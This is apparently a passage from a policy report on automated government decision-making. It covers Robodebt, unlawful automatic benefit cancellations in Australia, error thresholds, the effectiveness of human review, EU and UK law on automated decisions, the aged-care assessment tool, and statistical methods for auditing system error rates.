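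The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code 97 times, according to The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times*. The inquiry's head said front-line and junior staff had properly raised concerns, but their superiors had not listened.

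The software did roughly what its designers wanted, so better programming would not have prevented any of this. It would have helped if ministers and outside lawyers could have read a document that set the averaging rule beside the section of the act it was supposed to carry out.

### When the law changed and the system did not

An unchanged system can also become unlawful when the law changes. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework enforces the conditions on unemployment payments, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. People who repeatedly fail to meet them enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure leads to the loss of the payment for at least four weeks. Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to impose the penalty if a person in this zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, making the penalty discretionary.

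Because of that word, officials also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response to the person's failure. It might not be, for example, if someone missed a morning appointment but attended later the same day. But the software had no step for this decision. It still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse. This happened to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful.

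The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had itself asked for the amendment. Its policy staff meant the new wording only to reflect existing practice, and assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the software worked. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment, and gave no thought to automation. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a discussion a few days later, the department wrote that the agency had identified no effects on its work.

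Routine checks missed the problem too. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not show the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had tested those rules against the statute. Services Australia looked for decisions the law did not support, but assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

Outside lawyers raised the issue in September 2023, while advising on something else. The department had draft advice by March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. In the Ombudsman's view, the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. The 2022 act had also required the department's secretary to issue a set of protections for people using digital employment services, but the secretary had not done so more than three years later.

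In 2023 the department fixed two older faults that had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. The fixes created a third fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

The department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations, but fixing the system has been slow. Shepparton News reported that the department's secretary told a Senate committee the department needed an extended period to do so. Brennan and colleagues note that the 2026 budget lists the framework as an "unquantifiable liability".

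### How sure the office must be

Some instructions contain a number, and choosing that number is also a policy decision. Suppose the benefits office buys a model that estimates the probability *p* that a claimant owes the office money. The office must decide how high *p* has to be before it accuses anybody. Let F be the harm from a false accusation and M the harm from missing someone who owes money.

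If the office accuses the claimant, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is pM. It should therefore accuse when

(1 − p)F < pM

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Suppose 1,000 claimants each have a 0.6 probability of owing money. About 600 owe money and 400 do not. With a ratio of nine to one, accusing them all does 400 × 9 = 3,600 units of harm and leaving them alone does 600, so the office should leave them alone.

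By the same formula, a threshold of t implies that a false accusation is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed case. A supplier who delivers the model with a threshold of 0.5 has decided that the two errors are equally bad. A threshold of 0.2 implies that missing one debtor is as bad as accusing four innocent people. Some offices may instead accuse as many people as their investigators can handle. This also implies a ratio, which changes when they hire more investigators.

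All this assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If only 70 of every 100 people whom the model rates at 0.9 owe anything, the office will wrongly accuse 30 in every 100 instead of the ten it expected. Each action also needs its own threshold, because a letter asking for payslips harms an honest claimant far less than a formal accusation does. If an unnecessary letter is only a ninth as bad as a missed debt, the office can send one when the probability of a debt is at least 0.1.

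Measuring both costs only in money leads to strange results. If the office prices every false accusation at A$900, it must be 90 per cent sure before accusing someone over a sum of A$100, but only 10 per cent sure when the sum is A$8,100. It would therefore require the least evidence for the largest accusations, which are the most frightening.

Where the law makes a debt depend on actual fortnightly earnings, the office has to establish those earnings before it can treat a person as owing money, even if a model gives a high probability of a debt. The model can only help the office choose whose earnings to check.

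The ratio of F to M expresses which mistake the public would rather risk, which philosophers discuss as the problem of inductive risk. Parliament, or a minister who answers to it, should set the ratio, not the supplier or the office's statisticians. The minister can record the choice in a short published instrument that parliament can veto. The instrument might provide that the office treats one false accusation as being as bad as nine missed debts, and so accuses nobody when the probability of a debt is below 0.9. It should also give the minister's reasons, the expected number of each mistake per year, and a date for review.

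Any threshold the office uses will lead it to accuse some number of innocent people. Ministers may resist choosing that number, because few would want to announce that the office expects to accuse 400 innocent people next year. If they don't choose it, the decision has been made by whoever configured the software.

### From statute to instruction, line by line

Before a system goes live, the office should list each phrase of the law next to the instruction that carries it out. Part of the benefits office's list might look like this.

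| Words of the law | Instruction | Value choice | Owner | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Income in the fortnight" | Use earnings for that fortnight; if they are missing, ask the employer; never divide an annual total | Who must prove what when records are missing | Minister | A$26,000 earned in 13 fortnights, none of them on benefit: no debt |
| "Good reason" for a late report | Accept the listed reasons; send all others to an official | Which reasons need no further thought | Director of the office | Specialist on leave: goes to an official |
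| "May" end the payment | Ask the official whether ending it is appropriate, and wait for an answer | What officials should take into account | Director of the office | Appointment missed at nine, attended at three: the official can continue the payment |
| "Reason to suspect" an overpayment | Open a case above the published threshold | How much worse a false accusation is than a missed debt | Minister | Probability just below the threshold: no case |

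Staff should check the map in both directions. This will reveal phrases in the law that no instruction carries out, such as a forgotten exception to the food-stamp limit, and instructions with no source in the law, such as Colorado's income limit for cancer patients. For a trained model, the map must also cover the choice of past cases and the definition of what the model predicts. For a language model, it must cover every sentence of the prompt, including "Be fair but firm".

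A named person with the authority to make a value choice should own it, sign the entry, and be able to explain it to a tribunal or committee. When that person leaves, their successor should read and sign the entry. In the Australian employment department, each team could assume that the other had understood the amendment because neither had to sign for the instruction that the amendment affected.

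Citron recommends that independent policy experts write test cases, including unusual ones, with the expected answers. The agency should run them before launch, while it introduces the system, and every time policy changes. Some cases may be worth keeping secret, so that a supplier can't write code just to pass them. The expected answers have to come from the statute, because Robodebt's averaging and the automatic cancellations would both have passed tests based on the designers' own rules.

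Whoever drafts an amendment should search the map for each word it alters, even if everyone believes that nothing will change in practice. In 2021 a search for "must" would have led to the automatic cancellation. The office should run the tests again after a repair or a new version of the model. It should run each test several times for a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time. If the system has not passed by the day an amendment takes effect, officials should take over the affected step until it passes.

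## Dividing decisions between officials and systems

The benefits office's instructions already send some cases to an official, such as a late report with an unlisted excuse. The office must also decide whether officials should see all, some or none of the other claims, and what they should do when a system has already produced an answer.

### Five ways to share the work

In the most cautious arrangement, the system only gathers evidence. It fetches a claimant's payslips and hospital records, and an official reads them and decides, so the person who signs the decision has thought about the claim. This suits judgments such as whether a warehouse worker can reasonably be expected to work, but it saves only the time officials used to spend searching for documents.

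A system that recommends an outcome saves more time, and ministers find it easy to defend because a person still signs the decision. This arrangement can also combine the system's accuracy with what the official knows, such as the contents of a hospital letter the system never received. All this depends on officials noticing when a recommendation is wrong. From 2014 Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The figure alone can't show whether the program was almost always right or almost nobody was checking.

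Under a third arrangement, the system decides routine cases and refers the rest to officials. German tax offices may issue fully automated assessments, but the tax code requires officials to examine the returns that a risk filter selects, along with a random sample. Officials may also choose to examine any other return. They need the random sample because a filter can't refer a mistake it has no means of detecting. A benefits system that treats one good month's earnings as typical of the year may give its result a high confidence score, so a rule that refers only low-confidence cases would miss many claims from people with irregular incomes. The office should refer all such claims, whatever their confidence scores, and any claim with a document that the system cannot read.

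The office could also let the system grant claims but never refuse them. If the system flags 30,000 of the 100,000 claims as likely refusals, officials would need 30,000 hours to decide them, the work of about 18 full-time staff. This would protect sick people from wrongful refusals by a faulty program but not public funds from overpayments, which claimants rarely report.

The last possibility is to let the system decide everything. For adding up payslips, this may be the most honest choice, because an official would only repeat the sum. The system is quick and treats identical records identically. But every mistake stands until a claimant complains or an auditor finds it.

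### What six minutes of checking buys

Many offices would prefer a compromise in which the system decides every claim and an official checks each result. In the running example, the system gets 5,000 of 100,000 claims wrong. Suppose officials spend six minutes on each result, catch 20 per cent of the mistakes, and wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the correct decisions.

The officials correct 1,000 of the 5,000 mistakes, but they also overturn 1 per cent of the 95,000 correct decisions, which creates 950 new mistakes. The total falls to 4,950. The office has used about six people, a tenth of the 61 it would need to decide every claim in full, to remove 50 mistakes. If the same six had decided the irregular-income claims instead, 2,800 mistakes would have remained.

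If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of mistakes that reviewers catch and *w* the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn, reviewing reduces mistakes only when

c × e > w × (1 − e)

If a system gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong, review reduces the number of errors only when reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The required ratio rises as the system becomes more accurate.

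| System's mistakes | Caught (20%) | Newly created (1%) | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 8,900 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 990 | 1,790 |

Reviewers who helped somewhat when the office bought the system would therefore nearly double its mistakes once the supplier had improved it. An office that wants to keep the reviewers could let them flag claims for a full second decision but not change the results themselves. With the original system, they would flag 1,950 claims. At about an hour each, the second decisions would require a little over one extra post. If the officials making those decisions are careful, they would remove most of the new mistakes.

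### What people do with a system's advice

Experiments are needed to find out how often reviewers catch mistakes. *Automation bias* can lead officials to accept wrong outputs or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype one already holds.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both in three Dutch experiments. Participants considered whether a school should renew teachers' contracts, and saw a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. In the second, 904 people followed a negative prediction more readily when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority, and it again made no difference whether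 the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that these officials were more careful because the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by relying on a discriminatory algorithm.

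These results show that people do not trust an algorithm more than an expert. This offers only limited reassurance about automation bias, because people could still accept too many wrong answers from both.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in an experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases together with a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate mistakes. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, although all of them had been trained to use AI. The group was small and the patients were fictional. But the doctors knew the subject professionally and their training had given them some warning, whereas an official checking a forecast about a damaged spine has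 neither medical training nor much time.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge received a risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessment scored how likely the defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that receiving the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Letting the risk score decide alone would have made them less accurate, and so would letting a language model decide, though newer models might do better.

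Experienced staff can also spot a faulty output. In one Pennsylvania county, workers who take calls about suspected child abuse see a score estimating how likely the child is to need removal from home. For a time, a technical fault made some of these scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where a supervisor had to approve overriding it. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

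Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to improve results when the people were better than the system, and to worsen them when the system was better. This favours assigning each kind of claim to whichever of the two handles it better. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reached much the same conclusion about X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists in their experiment gave the software's prediction too little weight and treated it as if it were independent of what they had already seen in the image. Unless radiologists could be taught to avoid these errors, the best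 policy was usually to leave a case either to the radiologist or to the software.

Governments have mostly legislated as though review works. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask. Green also argued that requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe and lets an agency blame the front-line official who failed to correct it. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that its planned oversight works before using the system. The public would then have a chance to reject the plan. The Pennsylvania study suggests that Green is too pessimistic about staff who have their own information and the authority to act on it. But Green seems right to put the burden of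 proof on the agency, since it can measure how its reviewers perform and a claimant cannot.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need the last of these. Because the right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, the rule seems easy to avoid by paying someone to approve whatever the system produces.

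The EU's Court of Justice has made this harder. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the Court relied on the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain how the score worked and SCHUFA would otherwise have had no duty to.

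If officials in the benefits office accept nearly every recommended refusal, a court might, by the same reasoning, treat the recommendation as the decision. That reasoning would apply most easily where a separate supplier runs the model, as SCHUFA did. It is less certain to apply where the office runs its own system, because the court could instead ask whether the official played a real part in the decision.

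On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000, almost 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover in 2025. The fine is the largest so far under Article 22, and Uber is appealing. Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the breach to the "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that the fine is disproportionate and that its policies include human review. Uber also argues that only 126 drivers lost their accounts over ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver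 suspensions*.

The authority found no human intervention at all, so it did not decide how much would have been enough. According to the National Law Review, routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to qualify, and the reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from them. A Dutch appeal court took a similar view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. The court was not persuaded that Uber's employees had played more than a symbolic part.

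Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Judging from the doctors in Pakistan, that awareness may do little good. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The suppliers' duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data.

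Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replace a general ban on such decisions with permission subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. People must be told about such a decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records, and would apply to the warehouse worker's claim. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the British regulator holds that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London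 councils, adds that review should be timely and competent.

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. An office could therefore meet the legal requirements by giving its officials full authority, a thorough briefing and six minutes per case, and still end the year with 4,950 mistakes.

### Assessors who could not change the answer

In Australia's home care system, a person gathers the evidence and software decides, which is the reverse of the usual division. A trained assessor interviews an older person about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another rates how urgently the person needs it. There are eight levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire.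 At last, someone’s listening* puts the difference between neighbouring levels at A$5,300 to A$20,000.

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the result. By 1 November, when the new aged-care law took effect, the manuals prohibited this except in a few cases, such as end-of-life care, according to HelloCare (2025). The government had already decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate inquiry testimony covered by The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. An official called an assessment delegate still legally makes each decision, but has no choice in practice. The delegate must follow the methods set out in the rules, and these lead to the algorithm's answer, according to emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

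The department's defence was that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. This argument is serious because, if assessors differ in generosity, two people with the same needs may receive different amounts, and the one who gets less may never find out.

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, up from 170 in all of 2024–25. The department had finalised 606 of them. Many of these were withdrawn or ineligible, but 224 ended in a ruling on the result itself, and the department changed the result in 132 of those, or 59 per cent. People with strong cases are more likely to request a review, so 59 per cent is not the tool's error rate. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman's investigation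 did not establish that rate either.

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party voting against. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result they believe understates a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said this would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and make people wait about five months longer. Egan (2026) calls these figures unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. An override that works only upwards would add to spending, because downward corrections would no longer offset assessors' overestimates. Parliament could reduce that risk by allowing corrections both ways, or by having a second assessor re-examine a sample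 of the changes.

The government preferred narrower changes. In June it announced a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly missed how fast they were declining. It also let assessors reopen and amend their answers, though not the result. Experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a workaround. It helps when an assessor has ticked the wrong box, but if the answers are correct and the result is still wrong, it tempts the assessor to enter false ones, as caseworkers in Colorado did. Those answers then become part of the data that the department would use to improve the tool. Rae also promised that delegates could refer difficult cases to the department's secretary, who would have discretion over the result.

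The Ombudsman's report of 26 October recommended that delegates be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation. In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations on the home care programme, including that the law be changed immediately to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

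Unlike an official who spends six minutes on a finished file, assessors have met the person, often at home, and may have seen something that none of the questions covers. Lange's exception for reasons that a system plausibly did not consider therefore applies here. Nobody knows how many correct results assessors would overturn, which could seem a reason to side with the government. It would be sensible to allow the override, require a written reason, and measure how often a second assessor agrees.

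### Making review worth its cost

Officials who record their own answer before they see the system's cannot be anchored by it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they simply saw it with an explanation, but they liked these arrangements less. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a drawback to answering first. Among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

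An official who decides a claim before seeing the system's answer takes as long as one working without the system. In the benefits office, this would turn a six-minute check into a 60-minute decision, so the office has time for this only with claims it already refers to officials and a random sample of the others. When the two answers differ, a third person who does not know which came from the system should decide the claim.

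Time budgets have less research behind them, but a case at the American health insurer Cigna shows what can happen without one. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program speeds up payment for routine procedures. A manager can set a minimum time for each kind of claim and watch for reviewers who fall below it. This makes careful review possible but doesn't ensure it, because an official can leave a file open without reading it. The manager must also reduce the daily quota to match, since 60 files take six hours at six minutes each but 20 hours at 20 minutes each.

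Reviewers grow less attentive when mistakes are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Airports counter this by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they spotted them.

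A benefits office can test its officials by planting faulty recommendations among their files. If it plants 400 in a year and officials catch 80, it knows that they catch about 20 per cent, give or take four points. The planted mistakes must resemble the system's real ones, including irregular earnings that look steady, or the office will learn only that its staff can spot obvious mistakes. The office must also remove the planted files before anyone receives a letter. This is the only remedy discussed here that directly measures how many mistakes reviewers catch, and it also keeps them alert.

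The override rate is the easiest measure to track and also the easiest to misread. The reviewers who left the office with 4,950 mistakes overrode the system 1,950 times, a rate of just under 2 per cent, which might look like healthy scepticism, but almost half of those overrides were wrong. The office therefore needs a second, independent decision on samples of both overrides and acceptances. It should also compare override rates between groups of claimants, because an overall rate can hide differences between them. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied bail in Kentucky, where the state recommended release without a cash payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

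If a manager turns the override rate into a target, it will no longer be reliable evidence. Officials will approve decisions they doubt if they are told to override less, and make needless changes if they are told to override more. It is better for the manager to watch for sudden changes in the rate. If one official's rate falls from 3 per cent to zero in a month, the manager should first check that official's workload. If the whole office's rate doubles after an update, somebody should examine the system.

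## Testing a system and publishing how it performs

Planted files show whether officials are paying attention, but not how often the system itself is wrong, which claims it gets wrong, or whether it is getting worse. Other tests measure these things by comparing the system's answers with better-founded ones, so a minister can learn the results without understanding how the model works.

### Running the system beside the officials

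The cheapest way to test a system is to run it on old files, but this can overstate how well it performs. If officials made mistakes in those cases, a system that repeats them will score well. The files may also contain documents that arrived after the decision, which give the system information the official didn't have.

A *parallel run* avoids both problems. The system processes each new claim as it arrives, but nobody sees its answer until an official has decided, and only the official's decision counts. In the running example, officials get 8 per cent of claims wrong and the system 5 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, then in 1,000 claims only the official will be wrong in about 76, only the system in about 46, and both in about 4. Another person settles the roughly 125 disagreements blind, which takes about 125 hours instead of 1,000 for all the claims. That person should also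 decide some of the claims on which the two agree, because a system trained on officials' decisions may share their mistakes.

The test run has to last long enough to include unusual claims. For example, a run that ends before the harvest will include few claims from seasonal workers. The run should also use the exact version of the system that the office intends to launch.

A trial can stop an agency from launching a faulty system. Services Australia calculates the age pension with a program that is more than 40 years old, and in 2022 it piloted a replacement. The new calculator could not assess pensions accurately, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Age Pension* (2026), and the agency kept the old one.

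A parallel run tests the system alone. If officials will see its recommendations after the launch, the office also has to test how well officials decide with them. For example, it can show officials the recommendations for a random half of the claims, as researchers did with the judge in Wisconsin.

### How many claims to check

After the launch, officials should re-decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answers. Complaints and filters for doubtful-looking claims can't replace this sample, because each misses entire kinds of mistakes.

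Suppose officials check 300 random claims and find no mistakes. If the system's true error rate were 1 per cent, each claim would have a 0.99 chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 were right would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An office might check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no mistakes. A system with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time, so the office can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. When a check finds no mistakes, statisticians estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of claims checked. If the office handles 100,000 claims a year, the system could still make almost 1,000 mistakes.

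If the sample does contain mistakes, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of mistakes in the sample and n is the number of claims. The formula becomes unreliable for very small samples, so the row for ten claims below uses an exact method.

| Claims checked | Mistakes found | Likely error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | Below 1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.6% to 6.4% |
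| The 100 of those with irregular incomes | 30 | 21% to 39% |
| 10 from a smaller group | 3 | 7% to 65% |

A random sample of 1,000 claims will include about 100 from people with irregular incomes. That is enough to estimate the system's 30 per cent error rate on those claims to within 9 percentage points, and to be confident that it does worse on them than officials do.

Some agencies check far fewer. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs pays the age pension to about 3,800 veterans and their partners. Between November 2021 and April 2022 it completed 178 claims, checked two of them, and recorded a score of 100 per cent. By the same reasoning as before, two correct claims rule out only error rates above 78 per cent. The Australian National Audit Office reports that in the next six months the department checked 13 claims and found that 5 were right.

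A random sample is also a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Where the law fixes the calculation, the office can recalculate every award with a second program written by different people.

### Results by group and over time

Checking ten people from a small group reveals very little about that group, so the office should draw more claims from groups it is worried about. If it checks 500 claims from people with irregular incomes and 500 from everyone else, the margin of error for the first group falls from 9 percentage points to 4. The office must then weight the results by each group's share of all claims. The sample would contain about 161 mistakes in 1,000 claims, or 16 per cent, but the system's overall error rate would still be 5 per cent because people with irregular incomes make only a tenth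 of all claims.

The office should count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, since two groups with the same overall error rate may experience different kinds of mistake. It may also be unable to make every measure equal across groups. Suppose a model flags possible debts among 1,000 seasonal workers, of whom 400 owe money, and 2,000 salaried people, of whom 200 do. In both groups it flags half of those who owe money, and four out of five people it flags owe money. But it wrongly flags about 8% of the seasonal workers who owe nothing (50 of 600), compared with about 1% of the salaried people who owe nothing (25 of 1,800).

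| | Flagged | Flagged but owe nothing | Share of all who owe nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 250 | 50 | 50 of 600, or 8.3% |
| Salaried people | 125 | 25 | 25 of 1,800, or 1.4% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet an honest seasonal worker is six times as likely as an honest salaried person to receive one. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that, unless the groups owe money equally often or the predictions are perfect, no risk score can meet three conditions at once. A given score must correspond to the same chance of owing money in both groups, honest people must have the same average score in both, and so must people in debt. The minister therefore has to decide which inequality matters more, as well as set the threshold for accusing people.

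The office could check 250 random claims a month to notice changes over time. At an error rate of 5 per cent, it would expect to find 12 or 13 mistakes, and would find 23 or more by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. If more claimants had irregular incomes and the error rate rose to 10.6 per cent, as in the earlier example, the first month's sample would have about a four in five chance of containing at least 23 mistakes. The office would usually miss a rise to 7 per cent in a single month's sample, but over a year it would find about 210 mistakes instead of 150, more than chance would plausibly explain.

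Checking the monthly sample at an hour per claim takes just under two full-time staff, compared with six for the six-minute checks. This corrects few mistakes directly, but it shows where the large ones are.

### What happened to the people it refused

The office can check a forecast, such as whether the warehouse worker will recover within a year, only against later events, not against a second decision. It will normally observe those events only for people it pays. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem.

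Suppose the office relies on such forecasts to grant 70,000 claims and refuse 30,000. A year later it finds that 66,500 of the people it paid, or 95 per cent, are still unfit for work. The forecasts were right about 96,500 people if everyone the office refused has recovered, but only 66,500 if none of them has. Their accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 66.5 and 96.5 per cent, and checking more of the people the office paid will not narrow the range.

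Inviting a random sample of refused claimants to a medical examination a year later is an imperfect remedy. Some will not come, and they may well be the sickest or the ones who have found work. Being refused may also have affected the claimants' health.

A more informative method is to pay a few people whom the system would refuse. The office might give a one-year award to 200 of them, chosen at random. People who receive a payment stay in touch, so the office could examine them at the end of the year. If 30 of the 200 are still unfit, the wrongful refusal rate is about 15 per cent, give or take 5 percentage points, or between 3,000 and 6,000 people wrongly refused each year. Parliament would have to authorise these awards, because the act does not let the office pay people it believes to be ineligible. The office should never randomly refuse people whom the system would pay.

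Differences in how strict officials are can provide similar evidence at no extra cost. Suppose two officials each receive 1,000 files at random. The lenient one grants 800 awards, and 750 of the recipients are still unfit a year later. The strict one grants 700, and 680 of the recipients are still unfit. About 70 of the lenient official's 100 extra awards therefore went to people who needed them. This assumes that the lenient official would also pay everyone the strict one would, and it provides no evidence about people both would refuse. The method also stops working once a single system decides every case, because no official is left who might have paid the people it refuses.

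Appeals add some information, but only about people who appeal. Later events can't settle evaluative judgements, so the best available test of them is a careful second decision.

### Five billion dollars in wrong pensions

Australia's age pension shows how hard it can be to tell what a computer contributed to a large error. Services Australia pays the pension to 2.67 million people. Every year it reviews the circumstances of a sample of them and works out what each should have received. From these reviews, the Australian National Audit Office reported that between July 2021 and June 2024 pensioners received A$1.33 billion too little and A$3.67 billion too much. Allowing for sampling error, the total of A$5 billion could be from A$4.31 to A$5.68 billion.

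That is about 3 per cent of what the pension cost. The official target counts only dollars and allows 3 per cent, so it was nearly met even though 3,210 of the 10,764 pensioners in the samples, almost 30 per cent, were receiving the wrong amount.

These figures came from an audit of the whole programme, although Brennan and colleagues told the Senate that they came from a review of ISIS, the old computer system that calculates pensions. Most of the error began before the calculation. About A$3.71 billion, or 74 per cent, came from assets and investment income that pensioners had not declared or had declared wrongly, or that Services Australia had assessed wrongly. The agency generally accepted people's declarations without documents. It had also suspended an exchange of investment income data with the tax office in October 2023, in response to the Robodebt royal commission.

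Nobody can work out the computer's exact share because the reviews group its mistakes with staff mistakes as "administrative" errors. The reviews found at least one administrative error in 27 per cent of cases and at least one error by the pensioner in 91 per cent, but many of these errors did not affect the payment. The audit therefore provides no evidence that the system was to blame for the A$5 billion, but it does not rule out the system as a cause.

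One fault was certainly in the software. From about June 2010, when some people moved to the age pension from another payment, ISIS ignored retirement savings that the agency already had on record. Services Australia thought it had fixed the fault in 2019 but did not fix it until December 2022. It identified 175,032 affected pensioners and estimated possible overpayments of A$37 million, less than 1 per cent of the three-year total.

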